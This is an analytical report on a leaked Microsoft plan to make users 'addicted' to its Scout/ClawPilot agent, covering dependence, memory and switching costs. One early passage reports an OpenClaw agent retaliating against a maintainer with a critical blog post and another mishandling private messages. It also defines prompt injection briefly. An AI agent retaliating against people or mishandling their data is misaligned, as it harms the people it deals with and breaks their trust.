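# What the leaked Microsoft Scout documents said about user addiction and dependence

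## What Scout is and how its planning documents became public

Microsoft Scout is an AI agent for office work that Microsoft announced on 2 June 2026. On the same day, the news site 404 Media reported on an internal planning document for the product, titled "ClawPilot: Overview and Plan with Project Lobster". ClawPilot was Scout's internal name before the launch. The plan has three phases, the first headed "Make people addicted". Koebler and Maiberg (2026), in *Microsoft Wants to 'Make People Addicted' to Its New AI Assistant*, considered the stated goal of addicting users notable, but not the fact that Microsoft was building another AI tool. Two days after the report, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, disowned the document in a message to staff.

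The heading could refer to habit, dependence or addiction, which people often confuse in everyday speech. A habit is a behaviour that a familiar situation triggers with little thought. Dependence here means relying on a tool so much that doing without it is costly or difficult. Addiction, in the clinical sense, is impaired control over a behaviour that continues despite harm. An accountant who opens the inbox each morning when they sit down has a habit, and one who could not close the month's books without a certain program depends on it, but neither is addicted for that reason alone.

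### AI agents and OpenClaw

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions for a person, such as sending email, as well as answering questions. If two meetings clash, a chatbot can propose a new time and draft an apology, but the user still has to move the calendar entry and send the message. An agent with access to the calendar and mailbox can do both. How useful an agent is, and how much damage it can do, depends heavily on how much its owner lets it access.

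Scout runs on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program whose code anyone may read, copy and change. The developer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 as Clawdbot, and it was later renamed Moltbot and then OpenClaw. The programmer Willison (2026) describes it as a tool that runs on the user's own device and works with several messaging platforms. The owner can text it as they would a colleague. It can send email, edit a calendar, publish a blog post, manage files and browse the web. Early users called it "AI with hands", a phrase that Scientific American's *OpenClaw* quotes from social media.

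The program spread fast. By April 2026 its page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, had more than 354,000 stars, which users give to projects they like. OpenClaw's public directory listed over 44,000 "skills", add-ons that equip an agent for a particular job. The AI Economy's *How OpenClaw Could Transform Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reported both figures. Tencent, Alibaba Cloud and Nvidia had also released products built around OpenClaw by April. Steinberger had joined OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in February. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote at the time that OpenClaw would move to a foundation and remain open source (Fortune, 2026).

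It also had a poor reputation for security. Willison relayed the story of Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain a popular Python charting library. Shambaugh rejected a code contribution from an account that was apparently an OpenClaw agent, and the account replied with a link to a blog post it had written criticizing him. Another developer, Gavriel Cohen, found that his agent had downloaded all his WhatsApp messages insecurely, and wrote a rival program. Another worry is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page and the agent follows them as if they came from its owner.

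Microsoft's own security staff shared these worries. Their guidance, which GeekWire quoted before the launch, was to treat OpenClaw as "untrusted code execution with persistent credentials" and keep it off standard workstations. Persistent credentials are stored logins that stay valid, so anyone who hijacks the agent can keep using them. Nadella had compared the technology to a virus only months before. Microsoft was nonetheless building an office product on OpenClaw, and much of its launch material explained how it had addressed the security risks.

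### Scout at launch

Microsoft launched Scout as the first of a new category of agents called Autopilots, which stay active in the background and act without a fresh prompt each time. (From September 2026, Microsoft's Copilot app also had an agent named Autopilot, reportedly Scout renamed.) Users talk to Scout in Teams, Microsoft's program for workplace chat and meetings. It also connects to Outlook for email, and to OneDrive and SharePoint, where companies keep their files. A desktop app gives it access to the browser and to material on the user's computer.

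The work Microsoft described is mostly coordination. Scout can find meeting times across time zones, flag important meetings and prepare the papers for them. It can also block out calendar time before a deadline and point out stalled decisions. Microsoft said Scout would become more useful over time because a component called Work IQ learns how each user works and what they care about.

Bloomberg's *Microsoft Launches AI That Works Like an Executive Assistant* (2026) reports that Scout appears in a company's email and calendar systems as though it were another employee. Older assistants such as Microsoft's Copilot are visible only to the person using them. Scout has its own account in Entra, the Microsoft service that companies use to manage staff logins, so administrators can trace each action to the agent that took it. They can also limit what Scout can access and require a person to approve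 sensitive actions. Omar Shahine, the Microsoft executive in charge of Scout, compared it to a human assistant in an interview with WIRED, saying the point of having one is that "they're working when you're not working". McCall's *Microsoft Announces Scout, an Always-On AI Agent for Teams* reports that Shahine admitted in the same interview that his own agent had recently sent an email that was one long run-on sentence.

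Few people could use Scout in June. Microsoft opened it to selected customers in a private preview and to organisations in Frontier, its programme for testing experimental releases. An organisation had to enrol, set up its device-management policies and opt in, and users needed a licence for GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant. So when the leaked plan became news, nearly all the people who had used Scout for any length of time were Microsoft's own employees.

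### From Lobster to ClawPilot

Scout grew out of two separate projects by Microsoft employees, and the title of the leaked plan contains the names of both.

Lobster was an assistant that Shahine had built on OpenClaw in his spare time. He had spent more than 25 years at Microsoft and was running the Word team when he introduced it to readers of his personal newsletter in early 2026. Reletter's listing for the newsletter, *OmarKnows AI*, preserves the opening lines. He wrote that plenty of people had seen demonstrations of an agent ordering a pizza, but his was managing his inbox and tracking flights and parcels. He had long wanted a personal assistant but found good ones expensive. He explained that the assistant worked because he stopped thinking of it as a chatbot and started thinking of it as a "new hire". Pixel Envy's *Personal (Computer) Assistants*, a blog post that quotes this passage,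 calls the analogy perfect but describes struggling to think of anything to delegate, even with a dinner and a couple of trips to plan.

The household version is still a fair guide to how such a system works. It runs on a dedicated Mac, and the family reaches it through iMessage, Apple's text-message service. In *Lobster*, Shahine describes three agents with different permissions. The one that answers his messages has full access to email and files and can run programs. A second takes part in group chats and can read but not run anything, while a third serves the rest of the family and can use only shared calendars and reminders. Lobster also sends unprompted reminders about the weather, a meeting or a haircut. According to Microsoft's history of the product, the three agents had grown to nine after eight weeks.

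On 26 February Shahine demonstrated Lobster to the AI Accelerator, an incubation group inside Microsoft. Koebler and Maiberg, drawing on his blog, write that he was told to turn it into a real product. By 31 March he had a new job bringing OpenClaw and personal agents to Microsoft 365, the company's office software suite. The effort was called Project Lobster, and it was meant for people without technical skills who would never install OpenClaw themselves. On his website, Shahine later summed up his blog post about the change, "Lobster Got Hired", as the story of how "a weekend project became a career pivot" (Shahine, in *Press*).

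ClawPilot came from Jakob Werner, an engineer working on a similar idea at the same time. His desktop app, inspired by OpenClaw, would give anyone at Microsoft a personal assistant that met the company's security rules. Werner soon joined Shahine's small team, which called itself Ocean 11. Instead of executive assistants, the team's members used their own prototypes all day, so the people who planned the product were also among its heaviest users.

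Shahine hoped to build an agent that worked around the clock "with real access to your real life", and he wrote in a blog post that spring that people were eager for one. He told GeekWire that Microsoft's existing agents fell short because they could not order food for someone in back-to-back meetings or move a call that clashed with a family dinner.

Microsoft began piloting ClawPilot among its employees in March 2026, according to Koebler and Maiberg. Use seems to have grown suddenly. GeekWire reported more than 3,000 daily users on 1 May, up from 100 the week before. According to Microsoft's history of the project, thousands of employees downloaded the app within a couple of weeks. The leaked plan gives a figure of more than 1,000 employees, including Nadella. If that figure measures the same thing as GeekWire's, the passage dates from the last days of April, about a month before the launch,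 but none of the reports gives a date for the document.

The plan lists Shahine and Werner as its authors. Shahine led the product and Werner had built its first version, so the phrase about addiction came from the people in a position to carry out the plan. Their authorship does not show that anyone above them had approved the wording.

### The order of publication

Much about the project was public before the leak. Shahine had posted about ClawPilot on his blog and on LinkedIn, with screenshots, and GeekWire had described the pilot, the team and the name Project Lobster after interviewing him. The leak then revealed how the team meant to win users and what it planned to do once it had them.

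Microsoft announced Scout on Tuesday 2 June at Build, its developer conference in San Francisco. Koebler and Maiberg's report is timestamped 2:46 that afternoon and calls Scout "just-announced", so it followed the official announcement, if only by hours. They wrote that 404 Media had "seen" the plan, and they quoted from it and a second internal document about ClawPilot. They also spoke to Microsoft employees, granting them anonymity because the products and documents were private.

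Other outlets took up the story the next day. Android Authority published *Microsoft literally wants to 'make people addicted' to AI* (2026) at 3:45 a.m. New York time on 3 June, and Futurism published Landymore's *In Leaked Document, Microsoft Plots How to Get People "Addicted" to Its AI* (2026) shortly after 1 p.m. IBTimes UK's *'Saying the Quiet Part Out Loud'* was online by 4 June. Android Authority added a statement from Microsoft to its article on 5 June but left its reporting on the documents unchanged.

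None of these three outlets obtained the plan. Each credits 404 Media with finding it, and all their quotations from the plan and from unnamed Microsoft employees come from 404 Media's reporting. *Satya Nadella 'Not Sure' Who Said Microsoft Wanted to Make Addictive AI*, 404 Media's follow-up to its first report, calls Futurism's article an aggregation of 404 Media's reporting. The four articles therefore amount to a single source for what the plan says. McCall, writing for the trade magazine Business Chief, mistakenly says that 404 Media published the strategy document itself. The site published quotations and a description, and no full copy has appeared publicly.

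## What the documents say

The plan is titled "ClawPilot: Overview and Plan with Project Lobster". Below the title is a subheading, "ClawPilot Overall Plan", followed by the three phases. Reporters have quoted no more than a page of the document word for word. The rest is available only in paraphrase, some of it by writers who had not seen the document.

### The three phases

One line sums up the scheme as "Three phases from addictive app to agentic platform". Koebler and Maiberg attribute it only to "internal documentation", so it may not come from the plan itself. The Miami Herald's *Microsoft reveals strategy to "addict" users to new Scout AI agent* (2026) places it under the subheading "ClawPilot Overall Plan". It most likely belongs there, but the article relies on 404 Media for what the document says. "Agentic" means able to act for the user, and a platform is software on which other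 people can build tools. The line seems to describe a single program that people keep returning to and that later becomes a base for many kinds of automated work.

Phase one is headed "Make people addicted". The first of the three sentences under the heading is "Continue shipping the standalone ClawPilot experience." "Shipping" means releasing, and "standalone" presumably distinguishes the desktop app from whatever Microsoft would later build into its office suite.

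The next sentence lists three tasks for the team: to "Pilot the UX", to attract more users, and to create a "skill and tool ecosystem that makes people depend on it daily". Piloting the UX means testing the user experience (how the app looks and feels to use) on a limited group. Skills are the agent's add-ons, and tools are the programs and services it can operate. Rude Vulture's *Microsoft Has An Explicit Goal Of Getting You Hooked On AI* has "polish the UX" instead, but both of 404 Media's articles print "Pilot". This changes the meaning slightly, since "polish" implies a product that is more or less settled rather than one still being tested.

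The passage ends with the sentence "This is already happening organically." In business writing, organic growth happens without advertising or orders from management. "This" could refer to the daily dependence or to everything in the passage, including the growing number of users. Either way, the passage describes work already under way as well as work to come. Those already coming to depend on ClawPilot were Microsoft staff, its only users at the time. Koebler and Maiberg call the three phases a launch plan, which implies that the team meant to take the same approach with customers. That inference is reasonable, but the phase-one passage does not mention customers.

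The passage names new skills and tools as what makes people depend on the app. Those are functionality, so the passage does not put addiction ahead of usefulness in the way some accounts suggest. Notebookcheck's *AI addiction is Microsoft's primary ClawPilot goal, leaked documents reveal* (2026), for example, reports that functionality plays only a subordinate role in phase one. The plan did postpone some features, but not these skills and tools.

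Those later features are known only in paraphrase. Koebler and Maiberg write that the other phases involve connecting ClawPilot to other AI tools and eventually adding new features. Android Authority's "more AI services" and IBTimes UK's broader AI "networks" reword 404 Media's report and add no information. If the paraphrase follows the order of the document, phase two covers the connections and phase three covers the new features.

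Rude Vulture describes the later phases as largely technical, with integration into Microsoft's wider AI infrastructure and expansion into mobile and voice. The article cites Koebler for other details, so these may also have come from him, but it misquotes the best-known passage, which makes it a weak source for the rest. The headings of phases two and three remain unknown. They might be as blunt as the first, "Make people addicted", or so dull that the first would look like a joke.

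Notebookcheck reports that the document treats security and compliance as important things "to figure out moving forward", and objects that an app with access to sensitive accounts should not leave them for later. A pseudonymous blogger, ppb1701, quotes nearly the same words in *They Said the Quiet Part Out Loud. Again* and reads them as an order of priorities, with addiction first and security later. Neither quotes the whole sentence, which may have meant that the team had not started on security or that some questions were still open. When GeekWire interviewed Shahine that spring, he acknowledged that making the OpenClaw-based products safe enough for companies had to be "job No. 1". His public position was firmer than the leaked fragment, at least as the two writers present it.

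### The intended users and the second document

The plan describes ClawPilot as "a desktop personal assistant primarily built for knowledge workers". It names finance, legal, operations, HR and other staff "who have never heard of OpenClaw and will never open a terminal" (the window where programmers type commands). The app, which runs on Apple and Windows computers, "sits alongside you, learns how you work, and acts on your behalf". The plan lists its duties as managing the calendar, sorting the inbox, filing expenses, preparing meetings and running recurring workflows.

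These people were probably Microsoft's future customers, as readers have generally assumed, since Project Lobster aimed to bring OpenClaw to Microsoft 365. But the description would fit a plan to spread ClawPilot beyond Microsoft's engineers equally well. Microsoft also employs accountants, lawyers and HR staff, and Werner had built the app for anyone inside the company.

Shahine had already made most of this description public. In a blog post that GeekWire quoted, he wrote about a system that "prepares your day before you wake up" and follows up on tasks without being asked. He imagined a staff of agents, with a chief of staff, an executive assistant and specialists. The leaked text describes much the same product, but it also uses the words "addicted" and "addictive", which his public account did not.

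404 Media also saw a second internal document about ClawPilot. IBTimes UK calls it a separate briefing but gives no title, author or date. According to IBTimes UK, the briefing presents ClawPilot both as a way to speed up a person's own work and as a stand-in that can take over whole tasks. The briefing says ClawPilot "is not a smarter chatbot", then explains that it "takes actions on a real desktop" and "keeps working when you are not watching".

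This claim is about what the software can do, and is close to what Microsoft said publicly when it launched Scout. None of the quoted parts of the briefing concern addiction, unless the line about an "addictive app" comes from it. Android Authority and others write that "internal documents" show Microsoft wanting to addict people, but the heading and the passage under it come from only one document, the plan.

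### Authorship and the note about AI

404 Media reported in its follow-up article on the plan and its two authors, Shahine and Werner, that Shahine's name is at the top of the document. The site calls both of them executives in both of its articles. Shahine was a corporate vice president, but Microsoft gives Werner's title as Member of Technical Staff, so one senior executive and one engineer wrote the plan.

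According to a note in the plan, it was "co-created turn-by-turn with AI. Human verified every sentence." 404 Media therefore counts "some sort of AI writing tool" as a third author. The quoted text doesn't identify the tool or the human.

Writing turn by turn usually means that a person gives an AI model an instruction, reads the draft, and then corrects it or asks for something else. Shahine or Werner may have typed the word "addicted" during such an exchange, or the model may have generated it as part of a punchy heading that they kept. It may also have come from meeting notes or chat messages that they gave the model, in which case a colleague could have used it first. The quoted text fits all three possibilities equally well, and only the drafting history could show which is correct.

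If the note is accurate, somebody checked the heading and left it in, which rules out the most innocent explanation, that a machine produced the phrase and nobody read it. How much that shows depends on what "verified" meant. A person checking a planning document for errors looks at user numbers, product names and dates. They could pass a heading such as "Make people addicted", which contains no fact to get wrong, without asking how it would look to an outsider. The note is also the authors' own account of how they worked, and the model may have drafted that too.

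In Futurism, Landymore treats the affair partly as a blunder in phrasing and jokes that a Microsoft copywriter is in for a stern talking-to. 404 Media rejects the idea that this was a stray phrase from a junior writer, pointing out that Shahine conceived, pitched and led the product. The use of AI makes it harder to infer from one word what either man privately wanted. But both are still responsible for a plan that bears their names, just as a manager is responsible for a signed report that an assistant drafted.

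### Two readings of "addicted"

"Addicted" may be loose product jargon for using something every day, or it may be literal. Koebler and Maiberg read it literally, writing that the explicit goal of the people developing Scout "is to addict its users".

There is a fair case that "addictive" was jargon. People often call a game or television series addictive as praise, and one of the Microsoft employees who spoke to 404 Media assumed that every large technology company wants its software to be addicting. The summary line also reads like a slogan. It pairs "addictive app" with "agentic platform", and a writer or a language model could easily have chosen "addictive" because it begins and ends like "agentic".

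The Miami Herald's article, however, notes that "addicted" is not a normal word in product planning, least of all for business software. It observes that companies that make social media, games and streaming services routinely design for habitual use but rarely describe that goal in clinical terms. The technology writer Battelle (2026), in *Should AI Be Addictive?*, adds that the language of addiction has come to dominate criticism of the industry, particularly of apps such as Instagram, YouTube and TikTok. By 2026, then, the word was a familiar accusation, and an experienced executive would be expected to recognise it as one. Battelle also regards the term as a proxy for the advertising business, which profits from attention, and notes that Microsoft has the smallest advertising business of the big technology companies.

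The heading uses "addicted" and the summary line uses "addictive". This repetition also makes carelessness slightly less likely, but the second use may only echo the first, since people and models normally write a summary from the headings. If the summary line came from the other document, the evidence against carelessness would be stronger, because the word would then look like part of the team's ordinary vocabulary.

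The best evidence for what the heading means is the three-sentence passage under it, which describes phase one. One way to test each reading is to substitute it for the heading. "Get people to use it every day" fits tolerably, but it is too weak for a passage about software that people "depend on", since someone can open a weather app every morning and delete it without loss. "Make people lose control of their use" does not fit, because the passage does not concern craving, compulsion or harm. "Make people dependent on it" fits almost exactly and echoes the passage's own verb.

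The games site Kotaku reached the same conclusion in a scathing article. It argued that nobody had imagined employees craving to get back to the office so that Scout could write one more email, and that the authors plainly used "addicted" to mean dependent. The claim that it was "already happening organically" supports this. If the word had its clinical meaning, Shahine and Werner would have been reporting as good news that their colleagues, possibly including Nadella, were losing control over their use of a program that files expenses. They would also have been describing themselves, since their team used its own prototypes all day. The briefing also supports this reading, because software that works while nobody is watching does not need to hold anyone's attention.

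Kotaku did not think this made the plan harmless. It argued that AI companies can recover their enormous costs only by making users so dependent that they will pay much higher prices, or by selling users' data to advertisers. This argument is about the whole industry, and the plan as reported mentions neither prices nor advertising. Its later phases concern connections and features. A full copy might show whether the team had considered what users' dependence would be worth to Microsoft.

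Dependence can also be understood more generously. People depend on email and spreadsheets because they need what those programs do, and a team that wants to be useful will want people to rely on its product. The Miami Herald's article raises the question of whether the people who built Scout saw reliance as a benefit to customers or to Microsoft. The phase-one passage gives no reason why dependence would be good for the user, although the description of the app lists chores it would take over. On balance, the text supports reading the aim literally, but as daily dependence rather than clinical addiction. "Addicted" was an exaggerated word for this, and the writers may have chosen it as a joke, out of habit or because they liked the sound.

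### What remains unknown

Without the full text, nobody outside Microsoft and 404 Media can tell what surrounded the passage. The heading would look more like a bad joke if the text also said that users must be able to switch the agent off easily, and much worse if it set a target for hours spent in the app each week. The rest may be duller, since Koebler and Maiberg were writing a news story and naturally quoted the most striking parts.

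The date is also uncertain. The user count suggests late April, but it dates at most the sentence it appears in, because teams revise planning documents and can leave old figures in newer versions. The product still had its internal name, which fits a date before the June launch. It is also unclear whether 404 Media saw a finished plan or a draft.

The plan probably reached people beyond its authors, but not necessarily anyone with power over the product. It includes an "Overview" that explains from scratch what ClawPilot is and whom it is for. Shahine's own small team would not have needed that, which suggests the plan had readers elsewhere in the company. Rude Vulture, citing Koebler, reports that employees who had seen the document flagged it. The blogger ppb1701 states that the authors sent it to "stakeholders" but gives no evidence.

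None of the reports mentions anyone approving the plan. 404 Media calls it a strategy document and refers to the company's launch plan, and a corporate vice president's name on it lends those descriptions some support. But an executive can write a plan that superiors never read, and Nadella told staff that he did not know what the document was. Approval may not have mattered much in practice, because the team was already carrying out phase one when the plan was written, by releasing the app, adding users and building skills.

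## How the plan would make people depend on Scout every day

The phase-one passage presents daily dependence as the result of a "skill and tool ecosystem" but does not explain how one leads to the other. Microsoft's public documentation for Scout supplies much of that explanation. Microsoft wrote it for customers trying the preview, so it is good evidence of how the software works but not of what Shahine and Werner intended. Neither source mentions how hard it would be to stop using Scout, which matters a great deal for dependence, so that part is an inference from how the product works.

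| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| The standalone app gains users | Stated in the plan |
| Skills and tools widen what the app can do | Stated in the plan, with details in Microsoft's documentation |
| People hand over recurring tasks | The plan lists the tasks, and Microsoft's documentation explains how to delegate them. The link to dependence is an inference |
| The agent learns how each person works | Stated in the plan's description of the app and in Microsoft's documentation |
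| Leaving means rebuilding workflows and losing stored context | Inference |

### Users, skills and delegated tasks

The app's early growth apparently needed little promotion. Koebler and Maiberg quote a passage in which the plan describes ClawPilot as "one of the most requested internal tools at Microsoft", with "no marketing, no org-wide push". New users also improved the software. Employees outside the team kept submitting code changes, and the team rejected some, including a few of Shahine's own. In Microsoft's history of the project, Werner calls the principle behind this "gravity", meaning that a product should have so much influence that people with new ideas want to join it.

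Werner was talking about contributors, not customers, but the idea may explain why the plan mentions the user base and the ecosystem together. People who use an app are the most likely to write add-ons for it, and each add-on gives someone else a reason to try the app.

OpenClaw's documentation page *Skills* defines a skill as a text file of instructions on how and when an agent should use its tools. Microsoft uses the word the same way. In *A closer look at Work IQ*, Patton (2026) writes, "If skills describe what to do, tools do it." For example, access to a mailbox is a tool, and the instructions for turning a week's mail into a status report are a skill.

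Microsoft's user guide for Scout uses almost exactly that example. The user creates a folder called "weekly-report" and puts a file named SKILL.md in it. The file begins with a one-line description, followed by instructions to review the past week's sent mail, calendar events and completed tasks, then write a summary by project with decisions, obstacles and next steps. Scout finds the file by itself in later conversations. Shackley explains in *Sixty Days with Microsoft Scout* that a user can collect dozens of skills without slowing Scout down, because it loads each one only when a task needs it.

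Scout also comes with built-in skills. Microsoft's FAQ lists five, for Word, Excel, PowerPoint, shared Loop documents and interactive web pages. A Guide to Cloud, a practitioner's site, reports two more in the installed program. One is for expense reports and can match American Express charges and itemise hotel bills. The plan lists filing expenses among ClawPilot's duties, so this skill is a fairly direct example of the ecosystem the plan describes.

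The plan describes its users as people who will never open a terminal, so they are unlikely to enjoy writing a skill by hand, which involves creating a hidden folder and a file with a formatted header. Most would probably use skills from Microsoft or a colleague, or ask the agent to write one. OpenClaw already lets an agent save and update its own skills.

Recurring tasks are easier to delegate, and Scout handles them in two ways. "Heartbeat" repeats one standing instruction every 15 minutes to two hours, during working hours the user chooses. An "automation" is a separate task with its own schedule or condition, such as every Monday at nine. The user fills in a short form and describes the job in ordinary language. OpenClaw's agent similarly reads a checklist every 30 minutes by default, according to United Nations University's *The Lobster in the Machine*. TestingCatalog (2026), which looked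 at the desktop app soon after launch, found that users could also chain several steps into one routine and run a browser in the background.

Permissions limit how much a person can hand over at first. Before sending an email, Scout shows the user what it is about to do. The user can approve that one action or choose "Always allow", which lets Scout take similar actions in future without asking. Heartbeat has stricter rules because nobody is there to approve its actions. It skips any that would normally need approval and puts only generic content in outgoing messages. Users who trust Scout can therefore remove the approval requests one at a time, though cautious users might never delegate much.

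### What Scout stores about its user

Work IQ, the component that Microsoft says will make Scout more useful over time, has three layers, which Patton calls data, context, and skills and tools. The data layer covers what a company keeps in Microsoft 365, including email, files, meetings and chats, along with records of who communicates with whom. The context layer draws conclusions from this material, such as which projects matter to someone and whom they work with most.

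The context layer also includes explicit and implicit memory. Explicit memory is what the user asks the software to keep, such as a note that they dislike the passive voice. Implicit memory is what the software infers from past chats. As implicit memory grows, Patton writes, Copilot "can provide increasingly personal responses and actions". Patton is describing Copilot, but Scout draws on Work IQ too. A training slide in Microsoft's *Work IQ Fundamentals* lists a user's "style, preferences, habits, and workflows" as things the system learns.

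Scout's user guide describes a memory that fills without any effort by the user. Scout saves information it rates as important for future conversations and labels where each item came from. It can also search old sessions for how the user handled a similar problem. Werner says he designed the memory to work somewhat like a person's, so that items in regular use stay and neglected ones fade. If the design works, the stored context should reflect the user's current work instead of growing indefinitely.

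A worker who wants to move from Work IQ to another assistant cannot easily explain preferences and arrangements that they have forgotten. In Microsoft's account of its own use of the system, Anishkumar Ramakrishnan, a manager in its IT organisation, presents it as a benefit that Work IQ "remembers things that the user doesn't even remember themselves" about their past work. It probably is a benefit while the person keeps using the system.

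### The cost of leaving

Economists call the time, money and trouble of moving from one product to another a switching cost. The quoted parts of the plan don't mention switching costs, but Microsoft's marketing describes the main source of one. Microsoft's *The End of Starting Over* (2026) says people spend "valuable time getting AI assistants up to speed" and offers Work IQ's memory as the remedy. Anyone who moves to a rival loses that benefit and has to explain their role and preferences again, which will take longer the more Scout has stored.

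If a worker drops Scout but the company keeps Microsoft 365, the emails, files and meeting records stay where they are, and another agent could read them with permission. The worker loses Scout's memories, automations and list of approved actions. Leaving Microsoft 365 altogether is a much bigger job for a company, but most of that work would have been necessary before Scout existed.

Skills are the easiest part to move. They are ordinary text files, and Microsoft's *Agent Skills* describes the SKILL.md format as an open standard that other assistants can support. OpenClaw uses a compatible format. Rival developers have also built tools for switching. Nous Research's *OpenClaw Migration* explains how its Hermes agent copies a user's OpenClaw skills and converts OpenClaw's memory files into its own. OpenClaw has a command that imports skills from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

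Scout's memories look harder to move. The user guide explains how to view and delete them but not how to export them. It also explains how to import automations from GitHub but not how to send them elsewhere. A user could copy the text of each automation by hand, though a rival might lack some of the tools that the instructions call on. So the open format reduces the difficulty of leaving Scout but does not eliminate it.

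Kotaku explains the dependence differently, saying Microsoft hopes to put Scout in so many of its products that people cannot help relying on it. That would help, but the explanation fits phase one less well because that phase concerns a standalone app, and the plan leaves connecting ClawPilot to other AI tools until later. In phase one, dependence would have to come mainly from what the app did for people who had chosen to install it.

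### How well the Hook model fits

Most apps do little for people who are not using them. A social media company earns money when people look at the screen, so it has to keep drawing them back. According to Microsoft's launch post, Scout can keep working "even when your attention is elsewhere". This makes the plan hard to explain with the usual theory of habit-forming design.

The best-known version of that theory is the Hook model of Nir Eyal, a writer who worked in the video game and advertising industries. *Hooked*, by Eyal and Hoover, describes a habit-forming cycle in which a trigger prompts a person to act, the action brings a variable reward, and the person then invests something that improves the product for next time. No known passage of the plan cites the model, so comparing the two can show how much Scout works like a habit-forming app, but not where the team got its ideas.

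Eyal and Hoover illustrate the cycle with a young woman named Barbra. She sees a relative's photograph on Facebook, which is the trigger, and clicks on it, which is the action. The click takes her to Pinterest, a site for collecting pictures, where she finds the photograph among many others she did not expect. That unpredictable mixture is the variable reward, and she scrolls for 45 minutes. Saving pictures is the investment, because the site can then use them to show her ones that better suit her tastes on her next visit.

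Triggers matter less for Scout than for Pinterest. Eyal and Hoover distinguish external triggers, such as an email or an app icon, from internal ones, such as boredom or loneliness. Scout's requests for approval are external triggers. An internal trigger might also develop if workers who spot a calendar clash come to think of Scout immediately. But the ultimate goal of Eyal and Hoover's model is "unprompted user engagement", meaning that people return of their own accord, whereas a Scout heartbeat or automation keeps running whether or not they return.

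The action step fits early use of Scout well. Eyal and Hoover advise designers to make the action easy, and a worker can ask Scout for a meeting time in a single sentence. But once the worker automates that request, they no longer have an action to repeat, so full delegation can end the habit.

Variable reward is a poor fit for an assistant that files expenses. In *The Hooked Model*, an essay on his website Nir and Far, Eyal writes, "Feedback loops are all around us, but predictable ones don't create desire." He gives the example of a fridge, which nobody keeps opening to see the light come on, but people would if a different treat appeared each time. An expense assistant should be as predictable as the fridge light. If the result of an expense claim varied from week to week, the user would call it a fault and probably trust the assistant less.

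AI agents do surprise people, and stories of such surprises were part of OpenClaw's early appeal. In one story from United Nations University's article, a developer's agent negotiated $4,200 off a car by email while he slept. In another, a developer found that his agent had set up a dating profile for him. People who enjoy these surprises may well keep experimenting. Shahine and Werner's colleagues, many of whom were enthusiasts, may have used ClawPilot partly for this reason. But the accountants and lawyers described in the plan have less reason to want surprises from software that can write to their clients.

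Scout fits the investment phase of Eyal's model very well. Eyal's examples include stating preferences, providing data and learning to use new features, all of which make the next round better. A Scout user does the same by writing an automation, approving a type of action or correcting a draft. Eyal describes this phase as one in which the user does "a bit of work", but Scout also saves context while the user works, so the investment can grow without the user deciding to make it.

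The comparison suggests that people would keep using Scout mostly because of what they had built up with it. Craving for the next reward, which Eyal says distinguishes a hook from an ordinary feedback loop, would play a small part at most.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented to illustrate how the savings from using Scout and the difficulty of switching away from it could grow together. They are not estimates of what Scout achieves in practice.

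A sales manager spends two hours a week on her calendar, five on her inbox and one on expenses. She delegates the calendar to Scout in the first month, the inbox in the second and expenses in the third. She still spends two hours a week on messages that need her own judgement. She spends less time in Scout each month because she has fewer instructions to write and fewer actions to approve.

| Invented figures | End of month 1 | End of month 2 | End of month 3 |
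|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks delegated | Calendar | Calendar and inbox | Calendar, inbox and expenses |
| Weekly hours on chores done by hand | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Weekly hours spent in Scout | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Weekly hours saved, out of 8 | 0.5 | 4 | 5.5 |
| One-off hours needed to move to a rival | 2 | 7 | 11 |

After three months, moving to a rival would take her 11 hours. She would spend five rebuilding automations and skills, and six explaining her preferences again and correcting the new assistant's mistakes. Scout saves her that much time in two weeks.

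Suppose a rival would save her one hour a week more than Scout does. If she switched at the end of the first month, she would recover the time spent switching in two weeks. At the end of the third month, it would take 11 weeks. A busy person might reasonably put off a switch that takes that long to save any time overall, even to a better product. If she could import her skills and automations, so that rebuilding took one hour instead of five, switching would take seven hours in total and she would recover them in seven weeks.

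She could also leave Scout by going back to doing everything by hand, but she would lose 5.5 hours every week, or 253 hours over a working year of 46 weeks. Moving to a rival takes 11 hours, once. On these figures, she depends much more on having an assistant than on Scout in particular. The balance would change if no rival could do the work, if her employer allowed only Scout, or if she had forgotten how the expense system works.

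The 5.5 hours are a service to the manager, and she would be sorry to lose them, just as she would be sorry to lose a good human assistant. The 11 hours do nothing for her but protect Microsoft from competition, and would do so even if Scout stopped improving. The phase-one passage does not separate these two sources of dependence, though a team could increase the first while keeping the second low, for instance by letting users export their memories.

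### Why dependence can rise as screen time falls

In the example, the manager's time in Scout falls from an hour and a half a week to half an hour. Over the same two months, her weekly savings grow elevenfold, and the time she would need to move to a rival rises from 2 hours to 11. She spends less time in Scout because she has handed more over to it. By the third month, an hour with the app open would more likely mean that something had gone wrong.

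Microsoft later said its goal was "more time back" rather than more screen time. That is compatible with the plan's aim of daily dependence, because someone can gain several free hours a week from a tool and still find it very hard to give up. Low screen time would be good evidence against compulsive use, but it is a poor measure of dependence.

The usual measures of a product's success also become harder to interpret. Koebler and Maiberg quote Shahine reporting "Daily Usage with High Retention" among the employees who tried ClawPilot. (Retention is the share of people who still use a product a given time after starting.) He also mentioned the intensity of use, counting "chats, queries, workflows, skills". Chats and queries need a person's attention, but a workflow can run while the user is asleep. It is unclear from the quotation whether a day on which only a background task ran counted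 as daily use. If it did, a person could remain a daily user without thinking about the app for weeks.

Microsoft's income from agents doesn't have to depend on screen time either. Its Autopilot agent, which reportedly is Scout under a new name, runs in the cloud and "keeps working after you power off your laptop", according to Microsoft's *Introducing Autopilot, your personal and proactive agent* (2026). Customers pay for it by usage, on top of the $30 licence for Microsoft 365 Copilot, according to Quickenden's *Copilot Autopilot is coming* (2026), so a task that runs overnight can presumably earn Microsoft money without anyone looking at a screen. A company with such a product has a commercial reason to want people to delegate more work, but much less reason to want them to keep the app open.

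## Whether the use described amounts to addiction

In the parts reporters have quoted, the plan's evidence that daily dependence was "already happening organically" is how many Microsoft employees used ClawPilot and how often. Nobody has reported what happened when one of them tried to stop using it, which matters more than frequency of use in deciding whether someone is addicted.

### The usage claims

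The plan counts more than 1,000 people who had the app, including Nadella, but that count doesn't show how many of them would miss it. No report says how often Nadella opened it, and a chief executive has reasons other than need to try the company's new product.

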